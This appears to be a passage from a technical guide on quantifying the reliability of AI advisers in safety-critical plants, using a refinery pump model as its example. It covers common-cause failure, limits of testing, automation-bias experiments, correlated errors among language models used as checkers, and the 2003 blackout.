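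Engineers handle lasting faults through unavailability, the share of time during which a protection would not work if the plant needed it. Suppose a hidden fault arises at a rate of λ times a year, and staff test for it every T years. A fault can start at any point between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval:

Average unavailability ≈ λ × T / 2

A fault that arises 0.1 times a year, once a decade, gives 0.1 × 1 / 2 = 0.05 with yearly tests. With monthly tests T is one twelfth and the result is about 0.004. (The formula is an approximation that works while λ × T is small. The exact figure for yearly tests is 0.048.)

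The assessor then adds this contribution to the first one. For example, a fault of this kind might stop the model from detecting any bearing wear. If four bearings a year begin to fail and nobody would bring an inspection forward without the model, then with yearly tests the model misses 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 failing bearings a year. The barriers fail 1 time in 100, so this adds 0.002 accidents a year, as many as all the individual errors in the earlier example. Monthly tests cut the addition to less than a tenth of that, which justifies the hour's work.

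Staff could test the pump model by replaying vibration data recorded from a bearing that failed and checking that a warning reaches the planner's screen. The calculation assumes that the test finds every relevant fault and that staff repair it at once. However, replaying the same data every month will not reveal that the model no longer detects other kinds of wear. If the test misses one fault in five, and only an overhaul every ten years finds the rest, those missed faults arise 0.02 times a year and stay hidden for five years on average. They alone would leave the model with an undetected fault about 10% of the time, which is twice as much as with a complete yearly test.

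### The beta-factor model of common-cause failure

The analyst could name the loose sensor and put it in the fault tree. Many shared causes are harder to name in advance, such as a technician who miscalibrates every instrument on the same afternoon. The beta-factor model is a simple allowance for them. It splits the failures of each barrier into those that are its own and a share, β, that hits all the barriers together. If each of two barriers fails with probability Q:

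Probability that both fail ≈ ((1 − β) × Q)² + β × Q

Two barriers that each fail 1 time in 100 fail together 1 time in 10,000 if their failures are independent. If 10% of each barrier's failures come from a shared cause, that cause makes both fail with probability 0.001. The remaining failures coincide with probability 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. The total is 0.00108, about 11 times the figure for independent barriers.

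| Share of failures in common (β) | Both barriers fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 time in 10,000 | The same |
| 1% | 1 time in 5,050 | 2 times as often |
| 10% | 1 time in 925 | 11 times as often |
| 50% | 1 time in 199 | 50 times as often |
| 100% | 1 time in 100 | 100 times as often |

The pump's fault tree gives the same answer as the third row if the sensor reads low with probability 0.001 and M and A each have probability 0.009. Beta is, in effect, a one-member cut set for the causes nobody listed. It also explains why adding more of the same protection helps so little. A third barrier that shares the same 10% improves the result only from 1 in 925 to about 1 in 1,000.

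Now suppose the refinery, to reduce nuisance alarms, lets the model suppress the vibration alarm whenever the model rates the pump as healthy. When the model misjudges the bearing, the planner postpones the inspection and the backup alarm stays silent. In the fault tree, M now appears on both branches, so {M} becomes a single point of failure alongside {S}. Beta is 100% for model errors. With the same probabilities as before, the two barriers together fail about 1 time in 100, the same rate as either one alone.

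Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same problem in self-driving cars. Some designs add a safety system that checks the planned movements, but it uses the same perception data as the main system. If the perception software fails to detect a pedestrian, neither system accounts for the pedestrian, and the check passes.

Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, proposes treating AI in general as a dependent failure mode, instead of making the usual assumption of independence. He presented the paper in July 2026 at PSAM 18, a conference on probabilistic safety assessment. It comes closest to describing a mechanism when it points out that weaknesses in the data or the model spread to every function that relies on them, however good the individual subsystems are. He also separates three ways in which detection fails: the system doesn't recognise a hazard,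 misclassifies it, or recognises it correctly but sends no alert. Misclassifying a hazard can be worse than sending no alert, as in his example of a ship whose software mistakes an iceberg for floating debris and speeds up.

The proposal is plausible, and the alarm-suppressing model is a clear case of it, but Valiaveedu gives no data on how strong the dependence is and no model for calculating it. The paper therefore can't be used to set a value of beta for an AI adviser. His suggestion to count failures separately for each range of inputs is more immediately useful. If the pump model errs on 1 in 1,000 ordinary bearings and 1 in 10 unusual ones, the overall average hides the high error rate on unusual bearings, where a second model may also err.

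Two systems built by different teams may still fail on the same inputs. The classic evidence comes from conventional software. Knight and Leveson had people write 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, report that the versions failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000 on average, and that failures coincided far more often than they would have if the versions failed independently. The experimenters rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Bloomfield and Rushby think this happens because some situations are hard, so every system may get them wrong together. They have little doubt that diverse components generally make a system more reliable, but it is difficult to prove by how much in a particular case.

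A long record without joint failures doesn't show that redundant software versions fail independently. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours, but the true rate is once in 10 million. Joint failures are therefore a thousand times more frequent than the engineers believe, yet a hundred years of testing would have about a 92% chance of revealing none.

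### What testing can show

The hazardous error rate has to come from somewhere, and the obvious source is a trial. If the true rate is e, the chance of n correct recommendations in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean run is the solution of:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives e ≈ 3 / n

If a trial of n recommendations produces no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence. After 300 correct recommendations, a plant can claim that the error rate is probably below 1%. To claim a rate below 0.1%, it needs 3,000 correct recommendations with no errors. A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for a trial of 300.

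The trials must also resemble real use in the right proportions. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same program can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody then knew how to convert a result from one environment to another. Bloomfield and Rushby add that someone must judge every answer correctly. They consider even a target of 1 failure in 1,000 very demanding to test.

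For the pump, the important trials are the ones with worn bearings, because a model that rates everything as healthy would pass nearly all the others. Four bearings a year begin to fail at the refinery, so collecting 300 would take 75 years. The plant could borrow data from other refineries or damage bearings on a test rig, but it would then have to argue that those bearings wear the same way as its own. The National Academies consider this a general weakness of machine learning. A model's validity depends on its training data covering all the important ways new cases will differ, and nobody can check that before deployment.

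Testing cannot practically verify very low failure rates, as two papers from 1993 argued. Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a flight computer that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, it would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Engineers who tested ten copies side by side would wait about 114,000 years on average for the first failure, and one failure is far too few to estimate the rate well.

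They then ruled out two ways around the problem. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. They tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% as the programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 bugs, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. The other way is to have several versions of a program vote on the output. If three versions each failed once in a million runs and their failures were independent, two of them would fail together about 3 times in a trillion runs. But this calculation replaces one untestable claim with another, because nobody can run the versions long enough to show that they are independent.

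Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion from how debugging works. Testing finds frequent faults early and leaves rare ones, so each further improvement takes longer. After 40 failures in one command and control system, the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault of unlimited seriousness, so confidence in the program has to be established again. A retrained model likewise needs new evidence of reliability, because any clean record came from the previous version.

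Littlewood and Strigini argue that nobody could demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours for complex software, but they do not dismiss such strict targets as meaningless. Even at that rate, they note, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, so the target hardly seems excessive for one critical system among many.

Three decades have not overturned this limit on what testing can demonstrate. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood later called the reliability levels that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international functional-safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability that way is very difficult. Bloomfield and Rushby restate the limit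 by saying that after n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the odds of another n hours without one are about even.

A record of operation without failure supports stronger predictions when engineers have other information about the system. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if engineers have examined a design and are 95% confident that it contains no faults, n hours without failure make another 10n likely. This helps with a simple shutdown relay, which an engineer can take apart and understand. It helps much less with a neural network, because nobody yet understands how one works internally well enough to justify 95% confidence.

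### Why the AI itself may need less reliability

The reply to the 1993 arguments is that the AI system in a well-designed plant doesn't have to be reliable to one in a billion. Butler and Finelli also allowed that a slow system could be an exception if engineers can test it quickly. A flight computer processes ten or more inputs a second, while the pump model makes 2,000 recommendations a year. Someone still has to establish the right answer for every trial, but testing 3,000 cases at half an hour each would be possible, though expensive, since it would occupy one engineer for most of a year.

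Barriers do much more to lower the requirement. Suppose the refinery will accept one accident of this kind in 10,000 years. Rearranging the accident-frequency formula gives the highest hazardous error rate it can tolerate, and the 3/n rule turns that rate into a number of trials:

| Protection around the model | Tolerable hazardous error rate | Trials needed with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| None: every hazardous error causes an accident | 1 in 20 million | 60 million |
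| Staff catch 80%, 1 in 10 of the rest calls on the barriers, and these fail 1 time in 100 | 1 in 4,000 | 12,000 |
| The same, with a limit on postponements so that only 1 in 100 calls on the barriers | 1 in 400 | 1,200 |

The limit in the last row is a bounded output, meaning that the model can make recommendations only within a range that a simpler device or rule enforces. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an AI-controlled drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can check its position, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back, so the safety claim doesn't depend on the AI. Nuclear plants use layers of such protection. A control system runs the reactor, a limitation system intervenes if conditions near the edge of the safe range, and a shutdown system acts if they cross it. The limitation system may not be reliable enough to guarantee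 safety, but it reduces how often the shutdown system has to act.

The approach works best where a simple instrument can measure the danger. A few readings of pressure, temperature and flow indicate whether a reactor is in a safe state, and a vibration limit does roughly the same for a pump. No comparable instrument exists for detecting that an AI summary has left out a critical alarm. Simple guards can also be crude. Emergency braking protects a self-driving car from some forward collisions, but Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted human drivers' accidents into 37 categories, and braking is not the right response to all of them. Staff also have an incentive to disable a guard that intervenes too often.

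The smaller trial numbers also hold only if the barriers are independent of the model, which is hard to show by testing. If 5% of the undetected errors that the barriers are meant to stop also disable them, as in the loose sensor example, the middle row requires about 71,000 trials instead of 12,000. Giving the alarm its own sensor would be cheaper than running the extra trials.

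## Experiments on whether people and automated checks catch wrong recommendations

The accident-frequency formula includes a detection rate, the share of hazardous errors that the planner and the automated checks catch. In the refinery example, this rate was assumed to be 80%. Researchers can measure such a rate by giving people a mix of right and wrong recommendations and counting how many of the wrong ones they reject. The results range from about a fifth to more than nine-tenths, depending on the task, the participants and how hard the error is to see. Software that checks other software often fails on the same cases as the software it checks.

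### Errors of omission and commission

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, asked participants to monitor a simulated flight. Some had only the instruments, while others also had a computer that monitored the instruments, announced events that needed a response and recommended what to do. The computer was usually right, but it sometimes failed to announce an event or recommended the wrong action. The instruments were always correct, so anyone who checked them could have caught these mistakes.

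Even so, participants with the computer did worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events that the computer failed to announce (errors of omission) and followed wrong recommendations that the instruments and their own training contradicted (errors of commission). *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, quotes the researchers' explanation that automated cues seem to make people less likely to look for other information or to use all the information they have.

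A refinery planner who follows a model's wrong recommendation to postpone an inspection commits an error of commission. A technician who ignores a shaking pump because the model has raised no alert commits an error of omission. Most of the newer experiments test only errors of commission, since it is easy to show people a wrong suggestion and see whether they follow it. The detection rates from these experiments do not apply to missing alerts.

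### How often people follow wrong advice

One of the largest effects of wrong recommendations was in a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

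Part of that gap is the benefit of good advice, because the comparison is with correct suggestions rather than no suggestions. But wrong advice can also make people perform worse than they would alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy to significantly below the baseline.

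Pathologists seem more resistant at first sight. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI system's estimates on the screen. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level that a type of DNA test requires. In 38 of the 560 assisted assessments (7%), an expert who had been right without the AI switched to the wrong side, agreeing with the AI.

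The 7% is a share of all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so the experts may have followed a larger share of the wrong advice. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the threshold in a quarter of the assessments, or 140, the experts would have given up a correct answer in at least 27% of those cases. But every expert had the AI's help in the second round, so it is unknown how many estimates would have crossed the threshold after two weeks without it.

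The same experiment shows that an average improvement can hide harm. The experts' estimates were closer to the true percentage on average with the AI's help. But experts switched sides to agree with the AI 67 times, and 38 of those switches introduced a mistake while 29 corrected one.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer. On the easier images, where participants could check the advice against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public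 in 9.0%.

These percentages also include trials with correct advice. In trials with wrong advice, after adjusting for factors such as age and skill at the task, the figures are 8.3% and 18.2%. The cadets' training may explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove it, because people were not randomly assigned to West Point and the public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets.

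Whether people catch a mistake depends at least as much on the kind of error as on the kind of person. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 online workers check figures presented as an AI system's extractions from companies' greenhouse-gas tables. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, and 4 of the 7 that counted towards the results were wrong. Participants caught 82% of errors in the digits, about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell, and 31% of errors that they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules.

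Most planners would probably notice if a pump model gave a vibration reading of 71 mm/s instead of 7.1. But a mistaken recommendation that an inspection can wait six weeks looks like any other recommendation, and only someone who understands how the pump's bearing wears can tell that it is wrong. If the refinery's detection rate were 31% instead of 80%, staff would act on 6.9 hazardous errors a year instead of 2, and the accident frequency would rise from one in 500 years to about one in 145.

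| Experiment | Participants | Wrong advice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, as described in *Augmentation or erosion?* | 27 radiologists | 12 of the last 40 suggestions | 20% to 46% of ratings correct despite wrong advice, depending on experience |
| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 online workers | 4 of the 7 scored suggestions | 31% to 82% of errors caught, depending on the type |
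| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts | The AI system's own errors | A switch from right to wrong in 7% of all assessments |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 members of the public | Assigned at random | Wrong advice followed in 8% of cases by cadets and 18% by the public |

The results can't be compared from row to row because each experiment measures something slightly different. The share of errors caught is the closest match to a planner's detection rate, and even the best result in that row is only just above the refinery's assumed 80%.

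Language models raise the same problem, and their advice is more persuasive because they write fluent reasons for whatever they recommend. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of doctors who use ChatGPT-4o for diagnosis. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the doctors had training in AI and chose whether to use the model, and the trial compared erroneous recommendations with error-free ones. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) cites the trial as preliminary evidence that wrong advice can affect even doctors who know about AI.

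If people reliably filtered out a model's mistakes, a doctor with the model should do better than the model alone. *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews the trials, reports that doctors with GPT-4 did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone on decisions about patient care. A 2026 trial also did not show an advantage over the AI alone. These results don't rule out an advantage, but they are a poor basis for assuming that a human reviewer removes most of the errors.

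### Why a more accurate system can lower detection

The refinery's model makes one hazardous error in 200 recommendations. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, the planner has to spend 50 hours on average to find one. A planner who stops checking will probably see no harm at first, because there is about a 78% chance that the next 50 recommendations contain no hazardous error.

Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A better model can therefore make human checking less effective. Suppose an update halves the refinery model's hazardous errors from 10 a year to 5, but the planner, who now trusts it more, catches 60% of them instead of 80%. Staff would act on two errors a year both before and after the update. An assessor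 who still assumed the 80% detection rate would wrongly estimate that the number had fallen to one.

It is less clear how quickly people come to trust a system. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, but all 27 radiologists saw them, so the experiment can't show how much those suggestions affected what they did later. Beck and colleagues tested this by making the first three suggestions all right for some participants and all wrong for others. This made no meaningful difference to how participants handled the next seven. Three examples may be too few to build or destroy trust, and neither group had the experience of a planner who has watched a model be right for a year.

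People also rely on the system more when checking is hard or time is short. Half of the pathologists' assessments had a ten-second countdown. They switched from right to wrong in 19 of 280 assessments both with and without the countdown, but those wrong estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with it and 19 without it. With so few cases, this is only weak evidence that hurried staff make larger errors.

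### Explanations, confidence scores and other remedies

*AI Consilium* describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Explanations are usually proposed as a way to help staff spot bad reasoning, but visual explanations did not remove the effect in this study. In another study, explanations made doctors more likely to agree with the diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

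Citations have a similar problem. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered dermatology questions, then saw a language model's answer with its sources. They judged whether each source supported the answer and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, so the system helped them overall.

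In 48 decisions, the doctor had been right and the model was wrong. Doctors kept the correct answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought no source supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to support it. The researchers did not assign supportive sources at random, so some of the model's wrong answers that seemed to have support may also have been more plausible. But the result fits the other studies. If the pump model attached a page from the bearing manual to its advice that "the inspection can wait", the planner would probably find the advice more convincing, whether or not the page applied to that bearing.

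Confidence scores could help if wrong recommendations usually had low scores. Kahn and colleagues told participants either that the adviser had been extensively tested or that testing was still under way, regardless of whether its advice was correct. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. People respond to such labels, so a misleading one can do harm. A confidence score can also mislead, because a model that has never seen a certain kind of bearing wear may still report high confidence about it.

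Researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences designed a more direct test in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, giving doctors a figure for the model's general accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. Because the doctors receive both together, the trial can measure only their combined effect.

Another remedy is to have people decide before they see the advice. The doctors, pathologists and cadets all did this, and some still abandoned correct answers. In an experiment by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, 81 members of the public chose a diagnosis for a described patient and then heard a recorded AI recommendation. They changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of the trials where the recommendation differed from it. The researchers did not score any diagnosis as correct, so the experiment measured persuasion rather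 than error detection, but it shows that deciding first offers limited protection.

Deciding before seeing the system's answer also doesn't help when the person and the system make the same mistake. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues describe an earlier pathology experiment in which AI estimates reinforced experts' wrong estimates when the two matched. But if the planner records a date before the model's date appears, the plant can still count how often the planner defers to the model, and later check which date was right.

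The evidence that training helps is mixed. The cadets learn about AI in their education and followed wrong advice less often than the public, but the doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues also had training. A general course on AI may not help much if participants lack the specific knowledge to see that an answer is wrong. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, all participants had a tutorial and could read the rules at the bottom of every screen, but they still missed most of the errors that depended on those rules.

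Beck and colleagues also offered half of the participants a chance of a bonus for accuracy, which had no meaningful effect. Half also had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. These participants rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Missing a hazardous error usually does a refinery far more harm than carrying out an unnecessary inspection, so a refinery should not risk more missed errors to avoid unnecessary inspections. Software that lets a planner accept a postponement with one click but requires a written paragraph to refuse it discourages the safer choice.

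People who were sceptical about AI did better in this experiment because they overlooked fewer errors. However, they also rejected more correct suggestions, and their better performance may depend on other characteristics, so the result doesn't mean a plant should select planners by their opinions of AI.

Finally, a plant's supervisors can insert a few wrong recommendations among the real ones, count how many the planner catches, and explain the missed ones afterwards. The explanation matters because the participants who began with three wrong suggestions, without being told they were wrong, were no more alert later.

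Planted errors are probably more useful for measuring how often a planner catches wrong recommendations than for helping the planner catch more of them, and a precise measurement requires many planted errors. If the planner catches 16 of 20, the measured detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 94%. If the planner catches 80 of 100, the interval narrows to 71% to 87%. The planted errors also have to be as subtle as real ones, and the software must withdraw each one before anyone acts on it.

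Planting errors may also make the planner check more carefully, because there are more errors to find. Adding 50 planted errors a year to 10 real ones raises the error rate from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 34. More careful checking would be welcome, but the measured catch rate would then apply only while the plant kept adding errors.

### Independently written programs and second models

A second program could check the first for errors that people miss. Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

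The 27 versions make 351 different pairs. At their average failure rate, the expected number of joint failures over the million inputs, if failures were independent, would be at most:

351 × 0.0007 × 0.0007 × 1,000,000 ≈ 172

Two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, and as many as eight failed on a single input. The students had worked separately, but they had the same specification and the same difficult geometry to program.

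Language models share much more than a specification, since developers train them on overlapping data with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same one of the three wrong answers 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. On another set of questions, most with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed on 42% of their shared errors, against about 13% by chance.

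Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. But more accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A plant that replaces its checking model with a better one from another supplier may therefore gain less independence than it expects. The swap can still be worthwhile because the better model will usually make fewer mistakes, but its remaining mistakes are more likely to match those of the model it checks.

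A majority vote among many models doesn't reliably catch wrong answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often went to a more popular wrong answer. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models tested got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000.

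Shared errors also distort testing. Kim and colleagues had one model grade the others and found that it overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself. When the grader and the model it was grading made the same mistake, the grader marked the answer as correct. If the refinery used a language model to grade a trial of an AI adviser, the measured error rate could also be too low. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pair of models against known correct answers.

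These experiments used exam questions, and a pump model that reads vibration data may behave differently. When two models both get a four-option question wrong, they may still choose different answers, and the disagreement would alert someone. That can't happen when the question is whether a bearing is fit to run for six more weeks, because there is only one wrong answer and both models would give it.

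Suppose a second model reads the same data as the first and, on its own, would misjudge 1 failing bearing in 10. If its mistakes are independent of the first model's, it would miss 1 of the 10 hazardous errors a year, a detection rate of 90%. If it also misjudges half of the cases that the first model misjudges, it would miss 5, a detection rate of 50%. The supplier probably cannot provide data on how often both models misjudge the same cases.

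The second model also sometimes disagrees when the first is right. If it wrongly objects to 5% of the 1,990 safe recommendations, the planner gets about 100 false warnings a year along with 5 real ones. That could cause the same mistrust as the nuisance alarms in the earlier refinery incident. The check is still useful, but only if the planner reviews the warnings, because it narrows 2,000 recommendations to about 105 that deserve a closer look.

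A planner and a second model can also miss the same cases. If the planner alone catches 60% of hazardous errors and the second model catches 50%, together they catch 80% if their misses are unrelated. If the planner already catches everything the second model catches, the total stays at 60%. The beta-factor model accounts for such overlap between barriers, but someone has to measure how large it is.

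### Output limits, physical models and separate sensors

Some automated checks, such as the maximum inspection interval and the vibration rule described earlier, don't use a trained model, so they still operate when a kind of wear was absent from the model's training data. The vibration rule can miss early wear, though, because early wear may not raise the overall vibration very much.

A physical model can look for something more specific. When the outer ring of a bearing has a damaged spot, every ball that rolls over it produces a small knock. For a simple ball bearing with a stationary outer ring, the number of knocks per second is approximately:

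knocks per second = (n / 2) × r × (1 − d / D)

Here n is the number of balls, r the shaft's revolutions per second, d the diameter of a ball and D the diameter of the circle through the centres of the balls. With 9 balls, 30 revolutions per second and balls one-fifth as wide as the circle, the result is 4.5 × 30 × 0.8 = 108 per second. A program can look for a signal at that frequency even when the total vibration is still low.

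The formula comes from the geometry of the bearing, so it doesn't share the AI model's gaps in training, but it can still fail. If a technician fits a bearing with 11 balls and nobody updates the record, the program will check the wrong frequency. It may also miss problems that don't produce regular knocks, such as poor lubrication. If it uses the same loose sensor as the AI model, it works from the same bad data.

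A separate sensor covers that case if it is independent of the first. Two sensors on the same cable or power supply can fail together. The table compares the checks on three failures from the refinery example.

| Check | A loose sensor reads low | The model misjudges early wear | The model posts no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second AI model on the same data | Probably misses it | Catches the cases that don't also fool the second model | Catches it if the second model runs separately |
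| Vibration rule on the same sensor | Misses it | Catches it only once vibration passes the limit | Works as usual |
| Physical model on the same sensor | Probably misses it | Catches wear that causes regular knocks | Works as usual |
| Vibration rule on a separate sensor | Catches it once vibration passes the limit | Catches it only once vibration passes the limit | Works as usual |
| Maximum interval between inspections | Does not detect it, but limits the delay | Does not detect it, but limits the delay | Does not detect it, but limits the delay |

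These entries follow from the data each check uses, and the plant can test most of them. Staff can feed in a weak signal to imitate the loose sensor, replay a recording from a bearing that failed, and switch the model off for a day. A test may reveal connections missing from the diagram. For example, a supposedly separate alarm may get its data through the model's server.

For the pump, a physical model and a vibration rule on a separate sensor are a stronger check than two AI models, because they fail for different reasons, most of which an engineer can find by inspecting the equipment and its records. The maximum interval should apply in any case, since it works even if every detection method fails. A second AI model makes more sense where no simple measurement exists, such as when checking whether a summary has left out an important alarm. The assessor should then give it credit only for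 errors it has caught in a test with realistic examples.

### How far the results apply to real operations

None of these experiments with people took place in the control room of a power station, refinery or railway. Most of the recent ones are medical, and even those often differ from daily clinical work. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on language models in diagnosis comes from written cases or structured tasks rather than live consultations. A control-room operator must handle simultaneous alarms, phone calls and a process that keeps changing while they think.

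Participants without a stake in the outcome probably perform worse than people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four used experts on tasks that matched their work. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and no knowledge of it. Three studies that combined experts with realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of the bias. This suggests the 31% from the online experiment is too pessimistic for an experienced planner. But wrong suggestions had a very large effect on the radiologists, who were also experts on a familiar task.

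However, the experiments may overstate how often people would catch errors from a system that is nearly always right. Researchers need enough wrong advice to count, so 30% of the later suggestions given to the radiologists were wrong, as were more than half of those that counted in the online experiment. Only one in 200 of the recommendations the refinery's planner sees is wrong. The review by Lyell and Coiera suggests that people check less when errors are rare.

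The sessions are also short. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes, which is too little time to become bored or tired, or to get used to a system. Sessions this short also can't show whether people who have relied on a system for months lose the skill to judge its advice. Studies of deployed systems could test this.

An assessor can't calculate how far these biases cancel out, so it is safer to try a range of detection rates, such as 30%, 60% and 80%, and see whether the plant would still be acceptable at the lowest. For the refinery, these rates give 7, 4 and 2 undetected errors a year. If the plant is acceptable only at the highest rate, the safety case depends on a person noticing rare mistakes, and the plant needs either its own measurement of the detection rate or another barrier.

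Some evidence from ordinary practice suggests that such errors get through. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of automated heart-tracing readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting.

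## Accident investigations and the cost of undetected errors

The experiments end when someone accepts or rejects a recommendation, but accident investigations trace an error through to the damage it caused, and often give the time and cost of each step. The four cases below come from a power grid, an aircraft, an air traffic control centre and doctors' surgeries. All four used conventional software, which follows rules its programmers wrote, and in the aircraft the undetected error came from a sensor, not the code. The cases are still relevant to an AI assessment because the errors went undetected through weaknesses that AI systems share, such as reliance on a single input or a backup that ran the same program.

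### Missing alarms in the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the start to Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran part of the grid. Shortly after 14:14, the program that warned its operators of equipment problems stalled while processing an alarm, and no further alarms reached the screens or the log. The rest of the control system went on collecting correct data. The operators could have checked the grid by going through their displays, but they didn't know the alarm program had stalled.

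A FirstEnergy operator first told the company's IT staff about the missing alarms at 15:42, 88 minutes after the alarms had failed. By then three major transmission lines had also failed, the first at 15:05, all three because the company had let trees grow too close to them.

When FirstEnergy's main server failed at 14:41, the alarm program moved automatically to a backup server, still stalled, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Both failures sent a page to the IT staff, who restarted the main server by 15:08. Its diagnostics showed every process running, so they believed they had fixed the problem. The alarm program was still frozen, and they didn't ask the control room whether alarms were arriving.

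Other people tried to warn the operators. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility phoned about a line that had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy had no alarm for it, and the operator dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant. Later callers met similar disbelief. Participants in the simulated flights described earlier made the same kind of omission error when their computer failed to announce an event, but the operators also treated the lack of alarms as evidence that the callers were wrong, when they were right.

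MISO, which coordinated the grid across the region, should also have noticed the danger. Its state estimator combined measurements into a consistent picture of the network, which another program used to test what would happen if a line or power station failed. At about 12:15 the estimator began to give poor results because it had the wrong status for one line. The estimator normally ran automatically every five minutes, but an analyst switched this off while he corrected the status and forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch. Colleagues discovered this at about 14:40. The estimator then failed again because of a different line, which a MISO operator mistakenly said was in service. It returned to normal at 16:04, about two minutes before the failures began to spread across the grid.

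FirstEnergy's 88 minutes without alarms fell entirely within MISO's gap of almost four hours. The two faults had unrelated technical causes, so a fault tree would treat them as independent. Two brief, independent faults are unlikely to overlap, but these lasted long enough to do so because nobody was checking that the programs worked. Similarly, the unavailability caused by the hidden faults discussed earlier grows with the interval between tests.

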